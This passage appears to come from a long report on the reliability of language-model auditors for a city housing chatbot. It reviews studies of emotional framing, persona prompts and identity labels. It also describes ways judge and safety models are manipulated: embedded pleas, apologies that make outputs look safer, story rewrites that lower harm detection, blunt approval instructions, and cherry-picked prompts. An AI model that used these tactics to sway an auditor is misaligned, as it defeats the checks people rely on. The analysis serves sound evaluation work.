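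The direction of the effect could change with temperature, even within a single model. Raiyan ran each model at two temperatures, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. GPT-5.2 favoured the named child at a temperature of 0 (d = 0.44) and the statistical victims at 0.7 (d = −1.57). GPT-OSS-120B favoured the statistical victims at 0 (d = −0.39) and the named child at 0.7 (d = 2.64). The pooled effect of 0.22 is also uncertain. The paper's breakdown gives 0.24 at the lower temperature and 0.10 at the higher one, and about three quarters of the answers came from the higher one, which suggests a combined figure well below 0.22.

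Raiyan suspects that training models to please human raters strengthens the effect. The version of Llama 3 70B trained to follow instructions showed an effect of d = 1.38, compared with 0.47 for the base version. That is only one pair, and the smaller Llama pair adds no useful evidence because one version always gave $5 and the other often failed to answer in the required format.

Two features of the prompts may have exaggerated the effect. The text about Rokia includes a promise that the money will go to her and change her life, while the statistics describe a need but not what a gift would achieve. And in nine of the ten experiments, the model was told to answer "as a person would", so it may have been imitating how people are supposed to behave in such studies. Neutral audit prompts don't include this instruction, but imagine-self and persona prompts include something similar, so imitation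 could also distort the verdicts they produce.

A later experiment made a fairer comparison by varying only the amount of personal detail. Every version described a child in a medical center who might die of malnutrition and a treatable illness. The models gave $3.33 to an anonymous child and $3.59 to one with a name, a family and a favourite game (d = 0.25), so personal detail seemed to increase the amount given, but only by 26 cents.

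Raiyan added details about the victim one at a time. Stating that she was seven years old raised the average gift by 38 cents, but adding her sex, name and home town lowered it again, and only the full story brought it back up. A persona prompt that lists a tenant's age, sex and origin may therefore affect her weight in the ranking quite differently from one that tells her story.

### Reasoning instructions and warnings

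The experiment most relevant to the wording of an audit prompt compared three reasoning instructions with a baseline that had none. The step-by-step instruction asked the model to think about the situation, the donation's impact, how many people it could help and the most effective use of the money. The empathetic one, which is close to an imagine-other prompt, asked how the victims feel, what their daily life is like and how they suffer. The utilitarian one asked about lives saved per dollar and how to maximise total welfare.

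| Reasoning instruction | Named child | Statistics | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Empathetic | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Utilitarian | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Empathetic reasoning raised gifts to both kinds of victim, by 51 cents for the named child and 39 cents for the statistical victims. Most of this was a general increase in generosity, and only the 12-cent difference favoured the child. If an auditor's severity ratings rose in the same way, the order of its findings would stay much the same, but more of them would pass any fixed cutoff for action, much as they would after a threshold shift. The city could compensate by raising the cutoff, but only if it noticed that the ratings had risen.

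The empathetic instruction also produced a smaller gap than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, so an auditor that already reasons at length might not become more partial when told to consider people's feelings. Utilitarian reasoning closed the gap mostly by raising gifts to the statistical victims, which rose by 40 cents, while gifts to the child rose by 15 cents.

Surprisingly, step-by-step reasoning increased the effect, even though the instruction mentioned both numbers and effectiveness. Raiyan proposes that each written step adds another emotional justification to the last, but did not check this against the reasoning the models wrote. The explanation is doubtful because the answer format put the donation before the reasons. A model that followed the format strictly, and did no separate reasoning beforehand, would have chosen an amount before writing any justification. The wording of the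 instruction may have mattered more than the reasoning itself. The averages also hide opposite results, since GPT-OSS-20B gave much more to the statistical victims under the step-by-step instruction (d = −1.10).

Raiyan gave the models a lesson about the bias, much like the one in the human experiment, but it did not help. Gifts to the named child stayed the same, while gifts to the statistical victims fell by 18 cents, so the gap grew from 36 to 54 cents. This is nearly the reverse of the human result, to which Raiyan compares it, since people cut their gifts to the child. When asked about the effect directly, the models could identify it in 94.5% of cases, so they did not lack the information.

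The lesson described the bias without calling it a mistake, so a model told to answer as a person would might have read it as describing normal behaviour. But another experiment included a version that called the preference irrational and told the model to be consistent. The effect was still 0.27, not significantly different from the 0.35 and 0.30 with two versions that only described the bias. Telling the auditor in the audit prompt not to be swayed by vivid cases could easily fail in the same way.

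Unrelated material earlier in the conversation may also affect a model's answers. The average gift to the named child was $3.35 after five questions about feelings, such as what the model feels on imagining a newborn kitten, and $2.84 after five arithmetic problems. Gifts to the statistical victims hardly differed. No model was tested without one of these exercises, so it is unclear whether the feelings questions raised the gifts or the arithmetic lowered them. Either way, the difference is a reason to start a new conversation for each case, as is the carry-over that Mazaheri and Mazaheri found when models checked maths.

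### Comparing victims side by side

An audit that ranks harms could show the auditor several findings at once, in the hope that comparing them makes the audit fairer. Raiyan concludes that joint evaluation weakens the identifiable victim effect, but the experiment's most direct evidence suggests otherwise. When models considered the two causes separately, they gave Rokia $2.94 and the statistical victims $2.78. When they had to divide $5 among Rokia, a general fund for the millions affected and themselves, they gave Rokia $2.47 and the fund $1.28, so she received about two thirds of the money they gave away.

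Comparing outcomes may help a model account for their size more than it helps the model discount their vividness. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that models' emotional ratings rise less steeply as outcomes get bigger, and that the ratings become closer to proportional when models judge many outcomes together. Some of the flattening could come from the rating scale, which ran from −50 to +50, and the researchers did not test a wider one. This suggests that in an audit, a model might rate dollar losses more proportionately when it judges them in a list than when it judges them one at a time, but the list would not necessarily stop it from giving extra weight to a named person.

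### How models respond to the number of victims

Models showed quantity neglect most clearly when Raiyan described every victim in full, giving an average of $3.598 to one child and $3.594 to a group of eight. Without personal details, they gave the group less than the single child, $3.13 compared with $3.33. Identifying the victims therefore raised gifts to the group more than gifts to the single child, the opposite of what Kogut and Ritov reported in people.

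In a separate experiment, the number of hungry children ranged from one to three million. The average gift fell from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for three million, a drop of 28%. Comparisons, such as to a full football stadium, raised gifts a little at the largest numbers but did not stop the decline. Models again varied, with Llama 3 70B giving noticeably less as the numbers grew and Granite 3.3 8B and Qwen3-235B showing no trend.

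The experiment's design partly explains the drop. The prompt about a single victim gave the child's name and age (Amara, aged 6), while the larger groups were anonymous, so identification varied along with the number of victims. Giving less to a larger group can also be reasonable, because $5 can feed one child for a while but makes no visible difference to three million. In an audit, the number of people should count for much more, because correcting one fault in a chatbot helps everyone the fault affects.

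Raiyan also asked the models to rate their own distress and sympathy. Distress predicted the size of the gift better than sympathy did, which recalls Batson's distinction between personal distress and empathy. But the ratings are weak evidence that anything like distress caused the gifts, because the models rated themselves after choosing an amount and may only have repeated what people usually report.

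### Emotional wording and judgments of severity

Donations are an indirect measure of how serious a model rates a harm to be. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, measured this directly. They wrote several headlines for each of 60 events, half real and half invented, and asked four Chinese models to rate each event's severity on a five-point scale. Compared with a plain headline, one with emotional wording and an approximate number raised the rating by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and a positive one lowered it by 0.34 to 0.52 points. 29 pairs of naturally occurring headlines produced smaller differences of 0.19 to 0.54 points.

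Adding the full article reduced the distortion by 54% to 80%, depending on the model. The experiment can't separate the effect of emotional words from that of the approximate numbers, and the researchers give no confidence intervals for the differences. Still, an auditor that reads only a tenant's angry complaint is likely to rate the fault as more severe than one that also reads the conversation and the payment record.

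An emotional detail can also change which side a model takes. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) includes a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform. Adding the words "sleepless nights and anxiety" completely reversed the preference of some models in the GPT-4 and Claude series.

The experiment that comes closest to measuring discrimination used claims with a known right answer. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, took sets of four nearly identical claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For instance, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. They then added an emotional phrase such as "Feeling joy" to all four claims and had seven models rate how acceptable each one was.

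With emotional wording, reasonable claims usually still got higher ratings than unreasonable ones, but in some sets the order reversed, which a uniform shift in ratings would not cause. This happened in 18% of sets with positive emotions and 19% with negative ones for Qwen3-8B, and in 4% and 3% for GPT-5.1. Emotional wording may therefore damage a small model's ability to tell good claims from bad ones, while the larger models mostly kept this ability.

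Saim and Jiang also report that the lead of the reasonable claims shrank in 18% to 58% of sets. Those figures are harder to interpret, because random variation alone would shrink some leads, and the paper does not report how often the lead shrinks when the same question is repeated without an emotion. Remorse, although a negative emotion, unexpectedly made questionable acts more acceptable to the models. Four human raters showed no consistent shift, but that is too few people to establish that humans are immune.

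### Simulated feelings and changes of viewpoint

An imagine-self prompt goes further than emotional wording because it asks the auditor to produce a feeling before judging. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Sparks of Rationality* by prompting models to simulate a particular emotion. Most of the detailed results come from Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. It chose harsher punishments in legal cases when simulating anger and gave away more money when simulating sadness. When simulating even mild fear, it never gambled, whatever the odds.

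The effects may have been so extreme because the model treated the emotion as part of its instructions. In an example of its reasoning from the paper, the model works out that the gamble has the better expected value but declines it because the user wants it to show fear. An auditor told to imagine being a frightened tenant might likewise conclude that the user expects it to find serious harm.

More reassuringly, simulated anger and sadness made no consistent difference when the model set the level of assistance for welfare recipients, a task fairly close to the housing example. Tak and colleagues also found that reasoning made models' choices more consistent but could increase their response to a prompted emotion, so a stronger reasoner is not automatically safer for an imagine-self prompt.

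Changing the narrator's viewpoint affects whom a model blames, even if nobody mentions a feeling. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A separate model retold each post in the first or third person, without the forum's usual language. Four models changed their verdict in 24.3% of cases after a retelling, compared with 7.5% after trivial edits such as changing the weather. They also gave a different verdict on 4% to 13% of posts when they judged the same text again.

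Retelling the posts in the first person changed 21.3% of verdicts, and retelling them in the third person changed 27.3%. Both moved blame from a single party towards "everyone" or "no one", rather than simply increasing sympathy for the narrator. The original posts were already in the first person, so part of the change must come from the new style or the different wording of the question.

Routine changes to the prompt had effects of about the same size. When the prompt asked for the explanation before the verdict, 22.8% of verdicts changed, and moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5%. Such changes also affected reasoning models. If a perspective-taking prompt changes a fifth of an auditor's verdicts, the city should first check how many would have changed with a reworded neutral prompt.

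### Whose harm gets more weight

A victim's group can also affect the result. *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2025) used 6,050 short accounts of events that had made people feel emotions such as sadness, fear or pride. The prompt assigned one group identity to the model and one to the person in the account, and the model estimated the strength of the person's emotion from 0 to 100. The researchers tried every combination of identities on the same accounts, so the average differences came from the labels.

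Models generally predicted stronger emotions when the two identities matched. The gap was largest in Llama 3.1 8B. Based on the published averages, it was about 27 points for race or ethnicity, 29 for nationality and 37 for religion. When the prompt included an instruction to stay strictly loyal to the persona, the gap for nationality rose to about 74 points. Llama 3.1 70B showed a much smaller gap, which sometimes reversed for religion.

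A persona prompt that tells the auditor to respond as a recent immigrant like the tenant might therefore raise its estimate of her distress, and one that tells it to respond as a native-born official might lower it, with no new evidence. The study cannot show which estimate would be closer to what she feels. Hou and colleagues note that it is unclear what "perspective-taking" means for a language model.

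Raiyan found a smaller difference by nationality. A named girl from Appalachia in the United States received $4.08 and one from Mali received $3.80, although the girl from Mali weighed 28 pounds and the American girl 35. Most of the difference came from one model, GPT-OSS-20B.

*Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) reports that four models were more likely to blame the narrator of a dispute when the other party was a woman, and less likely when the narrator was a woman. An auditor could rate the same answer differently if the tenant persona were male.

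Models can rate a person more favorably just because that person was harmed. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, asked five models to rate the trustworthiness and moral character of Lucia, a student who lends a classmate her iPad. In one version the classmate returns it, and in the other the classmate breaks it. Lucia acts the same way in both, but all five models rated her higher when the iPad was broken, by 0.5 to 1.9 points on a nine-point scale. In an earlier study with human participants, the difference was 0.5.

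Liu aimed for only ten valid answers per model and version. The results for a more serious crime are hard to use because some models refused to answer and others had already given the highest rating. If the pattern holds, it matters most when an auditor has to decide whom to believe. Suppose the tenant says she sent the form on time and the city has no record of it. An auditor told to see her as the injured party may find her more credible for that reason alone.

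### Ranking one vivid harm against 10,000 small ones

Suppose the housing audit finds two faults. The buried deadline has cost one tenant $2,000, and the file contains her account of opening the arrears letter in front of her children. The chatbot also quotes an outdated fee, which has cost 10,000 tenants $4 each. The second fault has done $40,000 of damage, 20 times as much as the first, but nobody has written a moving account of it.

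Raiyan's donation figures give a rough idea of what could go wrong if an auditor ranked harms in the same way. The full personal story raised gifts to a single child by about 8%. If gifts fell steadily with each tenfold increase in victims, 10,000 people would receive about 17% less than one person. The missed deadline, which affected one person, cost 500 times as much per person as the wrong fee, which affected 10,000. Raising the deadline's rating by 8% for the story and lowering the fee's by 17% for the number of victims would make the deadline look about 650 times as serious, although its total cost was a twentieth of the fee's.

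Nearly all of that error comes from ignoring the number of people. The story changes the comparison by 8%, while ignoring the numbers changes it by a factor of about 12,000. Removing the tenant's name and her children from the file or adding a warning about vivid cases would hardly affect the ranking, even if the warning worked. Models may handle numbers better when they rank faults than when they give to charity, but the donation results are a good reason to test this before trusting a ranking.

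A safer method is to have the auditor separately estimate the loss to each person and the number of people affected, and to combine the two estimates outside the model. A perspective-taking prompt might help estimate the loss, because how much $4 or $2,000 matters depends on a tenant's circumstances, but it can't supply the number of people.

Rules other than multiplying the two are also defensible. Losing a home is worse than losing $2,000, and some people would say that no number of $4 losses outweighs it. The city can adopt that view as a policy, but it should do so openly instead of letting the policy depend on which model it happens to use.

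It should also check whether the woman in the vivid case is the only person affected or just the only one whose story is in the file.

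## Experiments on manipulating the auditor model

The distortions described so far arose by accident, but many people have a stake in what an audit finds. A tenant wants the city to uphold her complaint, the company that sold the chatbot wants a clean result, and a group campaigning against it wants a damning one. Any of them could try to insert a plea for sympathy into the text the auditor model reads. The audit's designer could choose the standpoint that produces the desired verdict, or use a moving first-person report to sway the officials who read the findings. Models resist pleas fairly well when clear rules decide the case. The designer's control over the question is a more serious problem, because a manipulated audit can look just like an honest one.

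### Pleas in the text under review

*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested eight models on rule-based decisions in healthcare, finance and education. In one case, an applicant with a credit score of 672 wants to refinance a mortgage, but the rules require 680. One version of the case adds a vivid account of hardship and danger, while another adds a passage of similar length about something irrelevant, such as a botanical garden. The correct decision in both versions is to refuse.

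Across all the cases, the hardship stories made almost no difference. Cohen's h, which measures the gap between two percentages, was 0.003, equivalent to a change of about 0.15 percentage points from an approval rate of 50%. Chun and Elkins cite human studies with values of 0.3 to 0.8, equivalent to 15 to 36 points, but those studies used other tasks. The models still resisted the stories when the prompt no longer included an instruction to ignore them. However, a blunt instruction to approve the application reversed the decisions of seven of the eight models, so their resistance to emotional appeals did not extend to manipulation in general.

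Appeals to pity also had little effect in *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), in which 14 models graded faulty solutions to maths problems from 0 to 5. For the four models reported in most detail, these appeals raised the average score in only 7 of 24 combinations of model and test, and by less than 1% on average in those seven. Appeals to consistency with the grader's earlier judgments raised it in 22 of the 24, but the average rise was only 3.55%, or roughly a tenth of a point. Every solution contained errors, so the experiment can't show whether persuasion made the models worse at telling correct solutions from faulty ones or just more generous to all solutions.

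Emotional language affects a model's judgment more when no rule settles the question. Saim and Jiang also added emotional phrases to descriptions of disputed everyday acts, such as cutting a teenage daughter off from the internet. On a seven-point scale, Qwen3-8B rated the acts 1.21 points more acceptable on average when the emotion was positive and 1.15 points less acceptable when it was negative. Ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash changed much less. In the housing case, rules settle whether the chatbot gave the right deadline but not whether its answer harmed the tenant, so a plea is more likely to affect the judgment of harm.

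The audited system's output can also influence the auditor. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant put an apology in front of an answer and asked 11 models whether this version or the original was safer. The two were otherwise identical, so the right response was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version almost every time, while Command R leaned towards the original. In a more realistic test comparing answers from two different models, adding apologies to one model's answers changed its win rate by at most 15 percentage points. A chatbot that apologises a lot could therefore look safer than it is.

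Even retelling an output as a story can hide harm from an auditor model. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) gave four specialised safety models 100 answers, half of them harmful, and then the same answers rewritten as stories. Human labels for the stories matched the original labels. The published error rates are enough to calculate d′ and the criterion c.

| Safety model | Sensitivity, original → story | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
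|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 88% → 64% | 22% → 14% | 1.95 → 1.44 | −0.20 → 0.36 |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 30% | 10% → 4% | 1.28 → 1.23 | 0.64 → 1.14 |
| WildGuard | 98% → 88% | 12% → 6% | 3.23 → 2.73 | −0.44 → 0.19 |
| Llama Guard | 96% → 98% | 12% → 18% | 2.93 → 2.97 | −0.29 → −0.57 |

Three of the four models flagged fewer answers when they read stories. HarmBench and WildGuard may also have become worse at telling harmful answers from harmless ones, but this is uncertain because d′, which measures that ability, has a standard error of about 0.3 to 0.5 with only 50 answers of each kind. The models are small and old, but these results are a reason not to assume that a narrative makes an auditor more alert to harm.

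### Choosing the standpoint that gives the wanted verdict

An audit designer can change how many conversations the model flags by choosing a different prompt, without pleading with the model. In the hypothetical audit of 1,000 conversations, the model flagged 105 with the neutral prompt and 206 with the perspective-taking prompt, although it separated harmful from harmless conversations equally well with both. A campaign group could accurately report that the auditor flagged about one conversation in five, and the chatbot's vendor could just as accurately report about one in ten.

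*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) studied system prompts, the standing instructions an organisation gives a model, which users usually can't see. The researchers tested six commercial models with descriptions of 50 demographic groups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as helping to maintain economic inequality when the system prompt stated that the user was a socialist, and as lacking courage when it stated that the user was a nationalist. When users mentioned their politics themselves, the model gave socialists and nationalists nearly the same neutral description of centrists.

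The models also ranked cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as four patients waiting for an organ. In five of the six models, the rankings differed more from those produced with no group named when the system prompt named the user's group than when the user's message named it. Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped the second and third patients when the system prompt, instead of the user's message, identified the user as Black.

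The comparison is flawed because the system prompt also told the model to answer in keeping with the user's identity, while the user's message did not. That instruction may have affected the results more than placement in the system prompt did. This would make the result more relevant to perspective-taking prompts, which also tell a model whose view to adopt. But the group was that of the person asking, not of the people in the queue, and the rankings had no correct order. The study therefore shows that a hidden instruction can steer a model, but it doesn't establish that the instruction makes the model's judgments worse.

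Asking an extra question can have a similar effect. *Outraged AI* (2025) examined decisions about whether to punish unfair behaviour at a cost. People and several models punished more when they also had to report their emotions. The increase was larger than in people for GPT-3.5 and two DeepSeek models, and about the same for o3-mini. An imagine-self prompt that asks "How would you feel?" before asking for a verdict includes a question of this kind.

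Some judge models are hard to steer by assigning them a role. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave small models six roles, including a strict judge, a lenient one and one with an industry viewpoint. The accuracy of the best judges varied by no more than 0.55% across roles. But they were checking answers against a reference solution, which left little room for a viewpoint to matter. An auditor deciding whether a long answer harmed a tenant has no such solution.

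*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criterion that a model was given for judging answers to health questions. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so in only 16.8% of pairs in one set of tests and 32.2% in another. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty despite a manual check. If the result holds, designers can't rely on an auditor to apply the standard they write, which limits manipulation by dishonest designers but also makes honest audits less reliable.

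The designer can get around this by trying many prompts and models and reporting only the most convenient result. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several paraphrases of each prompt. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing than another's. By choosing among these models and paraphrases, a researcher could produce a statistically significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect. The researcher could also hide a real effect in 98.1% of cases and reverse it in 68.3%.

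These tasks did not involve auditing for harm, but a claim that a chatbot fails immigrants more often than other tenants also rests on a difference between groups in the labels a model assigned. Perspective-taking gives the designer even more choices, because every case affects several people and each person can be described in many ways.

### Neutral prompts can be gamed too

A defender of perspective-taking prompts can reply that a neutral prompt is also written from a standpoint, though a less visible one. Asking whether "the claimant failed to report a change" draws attention to the tenant's duties, while asking whether "the city stopped her payments" draws attention to her loss.

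*Framing the Narrative* (2026) supports this reply. When matched questions used the vocabulary of opposing sides, seven open-weight models gave answers on opposite sides of the issue in 9.8% of pairs, and three closed models did so in 1.2%. These figures are based on the median of three scoring models. Using only the harshest scorer would have raised them to 20.5% and 11.3%.

Details with no obvious political content also affect models' judgments. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that models' scores changed with the score labels, the reference answer and the order of the scoring criteria. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang et al., 2026) showed that revised instructions can pass a validation test yet reduce accuracy in judging harmlessness on other data by up to 27.9%.

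Labeling a prompt "neutral" does not guarantee that it is neutral. But a neutral prompt that the city fixes in advance leaves less room for manipulation than a free choice among dozens of imagined tenants. A perspective-taking prompt would have much the same advantage if it were also fixed in advance.

### Vivid reports and the people who read them

An auditor model may ignore a sad story but still pass it on to someone who is influenced by it. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn had run with 31 US federal judges. In a war crimes appeal, some judges read about a defendant who regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, and others read about one who mocked the court and showed no remorse. These differences were not supposed to affect the legal question.

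The human judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant than that of the sympathetic one. GPT-4o was about 6 points less likely to do so, but this difference was not statistically significant. When precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, the judges upheld the conviction 40% of the time, while GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs.

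No judge mentioned sympathy when explaining the decision. Officials swayed by a tenant's story might likewise cite only the benefit rules, so their written reasons wouldn't reveal the influence. The sample was small, though, and a judge could reasonably have treated remorse as evidence of the defendant's state of mind at the time of the crimes.

Posner and Saran also told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. The model still treated the two defendants alike, but it stopped following precedent. This brought its verdicts closer to the judges' on average, but for the wrong reason. A city that checked only whether a new prompt brought the auditor's verdicts closer to its staff's could miss a failure like this.

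The experiment varied how likeable the defendant was, not whether the information came as a story or as statistics. The donation experiments about Rokia did compare the two, but larger studies mostly failed to reproduce the finding that people give more to an identified victim. A first-person report could therefore plausibly move a housing committee more than a table of missed deadlines, but this is not well established.

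Telling readers to discount the report may not be enough. Chun and Elkins cite a meta-analysis of 48 studies in which evidence still influenced jurors after they were told to disregard it, with an effect size (h) of about 0.30 to 0.45. A tenant's account could likewise influence readers even when it is labeled as simulated. That would be a problem because a model can invent moving details that no tenant experienced, as Gemini invented Mrs. Ainsworth and her worries.

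The way someone introduces a system can also affect how people judge it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' ratings of chatbots reflected their expectations more than the chatbots' performance. An audit report that opens with a distressed or delighted tenant may set readers' expectations for the rest of the report.

### Simulated approval

The vendor could use perspective-taking to its own advantage by having a model play 1,000 tenants who all say they are satisfied. It could show the result to the city or include it in the material the auditor model reads.

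False reports that others agree on an answer influence current models, within limits. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model chose a word to complete a sentence, first alone and then after reading that other participants had all picked a word it chose less often.

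| Word the invented participants picked | Increase in the model's choice of that word, with ten participants |
|---|---|
| One the model had sometimes used itself | 49 percentage points |
| A new word, close in meaning to its favourite | 30 points |
| A new word, moderately close in meaning | 24 points |
| A new word, far in meaning | 0 points |

A single invented participant produced a 22-point increase in the first case, and ten had little more effect than five. Switching from one suitable word to another is hardly a mistake, but the pattern suggests that invented approval would work best in borderline cases, such as an answer that is accurate but hard to read. The pattern also fits the results of Hwang and colleagues, where claims that most people agreed with a faulty solution lowered GPT-4o's scores on all six maths tests. Repetition may help the vendor too. In *Susceptibility to Influence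 of Large Language Models* (2023), Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues found that GPT-3, like people, rated statements as truer if it had seen them before.

A thousand simulated tenants are also much weaker evidence than a thousand real ones, because their answers come from the same model. If n answers have an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

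independent answers. With a correlation of 0.8, similar to the agreement that Yang and colleagues measured among GPT-OSS's personas, 1,000 simulated tenants are worth about 1.25 independent ones. Adding another million would not change that figure, and even real tenants may approve of an answer before they know that it has harmed them.

### Safeguards

Telling a model to ignore persuasion helps only partly. When Hwang and colleagues tried this on one model, the instruction weakened some appeals, including those to pity, but not others. Asking the model to reason step by step tended to make things worse, because the persuasive language carried over into its reasoning.

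Using several models has had mixed results. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that a carefully chosen panel agreed more closely with human judgments and was harder to mislead, but apologies and other superficial features still affected it. Laddha and colleagues found that majority voting among good judges raised accuracy by only 0.06%, and that letting the judges debate lowered it in every arrangement they tested.

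Human labels offer better protection against false positives (here, findings of effects that don't exist). Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels alone kept the false positive rate to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without correction. Statistical corrections also controlled false positives, but they could raise the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points, which is a serious drawback in an audit meant to find hidden harms.

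Other safeguards are only proposals so far. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their choice of model and prompt in advance and publish every combination they try. Neumann and colleagues want audits to cover system prompts. Registration would make it harder for designers to choose a standpoint after seeing the verdicts, if it also specified which affected people the auditor would imagine and how the prompt would describe them. Designers could still privately try many versions before registering one.

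## Comparisons between simulated standpoints and affected people's own judgments

When an auditor model takes a tenant's standpoint, the city needs to know whether real tenants would recognise themselves in what it writes. Several research teams have put the same questions to models and to members of the groups the models imitate. Under some conditions, models estimate a large group's average opinion better than individual people do. But when a model answers as one member of the group, it often sounds like an outsider and gives much the same answer each time.

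### Answers that resemble an outsider's

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, compared four models with 3,200 people in the United States. The study covered 16 identities, including Black women, members of Generation Z and people with impaired vision. The researchers prompted each model to speak from the perspective of a person with one of these identities living in America and to answer open questions, such as what life is like for that group or what its members think about immigration. Some human participants answered for their own group, while others imitated a group they did not belong to.

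The researchers used six measures to check whether a model's answers were closer to the insiders' or to the outsiders'. Testing four models gave 24 comparisons per identity for the question about life in America. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of the 24 for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two political questions, they were closer to the outsiders in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people and 27 for people with impaired vision, but only 15 for White people. Most other identities showed no such consistent pattern.

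Wang and colleagues trace this misportrayal to the training data. People writing online rarely say who they are, and those who mention a group often don't belong to it. A model that learns what usually follows the words "a blind person" therefore learns a good deal of what sighted people write. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it began by saying that it couldn't see images of crowds at the border. A sighted person imagining going blind would easily think of this, but it has little to do with anyone's opinion of immigration.

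Suppose a blind tenant uses the housing chatbot. An auditor that relies on a sighted person's idea of blindness might check the answer for pictures without descriptions, find only plain text and pass it. But the tenant listens to the answer through a screen reader, and the chat window closes when she hasn't typed for a minute, before the screen reader reaches the clause about the form. Someone who uses a screen reader every day would be more likely to think of the time limit.

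The risk may be smaller when the auditor only has to judge a text than when the auditor has to think of what could go wrong for somebody. Wang and colleagues also asked whether particular messages were toxic and found no misportrayal in that task, because answers differed little between identities.

Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the models' answers closer to those of Black participants. Names appear more often than group labels next to text written by the people they refer to. This fix is of little use for the blind tenant, since a name does not indicate that she is blind. The models date from 2023, and two had only 7 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues expect newer models to have the same problem as long as they are trained on ordinary web text in the same way, but they did not test this.

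### One version of the group, repeated

The same study found that models flatten groups, meaning they erase differences between members. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. When the researchers placed answers on a five-point scale, for instance by how hard they made life sound, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three points. The models' answers about being non-binary often included complaints that others ignore one's pronouns, as if all non-binary people used "they", but one human participant, who identified as transmasculine, used both "he" and "they".

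Training also helps explain this, because it rewards a model for predicting the most likely text, so common answers crowd out rare ones. Wang and colleagues tried to add variety by raising GPT-4's temperature, but its answers became nonsense before they were as varied in meaning as people's.

Suppose the city runs its auditor 100 times from the standpoint of a recent immigrant, and nearly every run reports that official English is hard to read. That is true for the tenant who missed her deadline. Another immigrant reads English well but works different hours each week, so the monthly income on his form is soon wrong, and the city later demands money back. None of the runs reports his problem, so the city could rewrite the answer in plain English and believe it had dealt with the harm to immigrants.

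Changing the persona can still help an audit that collects suggestions, but the personas need not be demographic. In one task, GPT-4 and the other models listed possible harms of an imaginary app for renting other people's personalities. Across this and two other tasks, answers without a persona tended to be the least varied. Personas based on hobbies, pets and favourite meals usually produced the most variety, and every model could reach its highest score without personas based on race, gender, age or disability. One measure exaggerated the benefit because the answers often mentioned the persona's own details, and nobody checked how many of the harms were realistic. Still, the results suggest that much of the variety comes from changing the prompt, regardless of what the model knows about the group.

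### What a demographic label adds to a prediction

A stricter test is whether a model can predict a particular person's judgment better once it knows that person's age, gender or ethnicity. According to Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) in *From Fallback to Frontline*, the study *Sociodemographic prompting is not yet an effective approach for simulating subjective judgments with LLMs* (Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that including such details in prompts does not reliably improve these predictions.

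*When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) reports a similar result for three small, older models. Each model predicted whether a given annotator would call a comment hateful or offensive, with and without the annotator's demographic details. The table includes the AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and like d′, the AUC does not depend on the threshold for flagging.

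| Model | Task | Accuracy, without → with details | AUC, without → with details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Hateful | 41% → 69% | 73% → 71% |
| Llama 2 7B | Offensive | 32% → 27% | 61% → 54% |
| Mistral 7B | Hateful | 33% → 29% | 62% → 64% |
| Mistral 7B | Offensive | 45% → 75% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2 7B | Hateful | 40% → 40% | 77% → 76% |
| Qwen2 7B | Offensive | 54% → 52% | 66% → 64% |

The details lowered the AUC in five of the six comparisons. Accuracy rose sharply twice, but both increases are misleading. Mistral reached 75% accuracy on offensive comments by giving nearly every comment the more common label.

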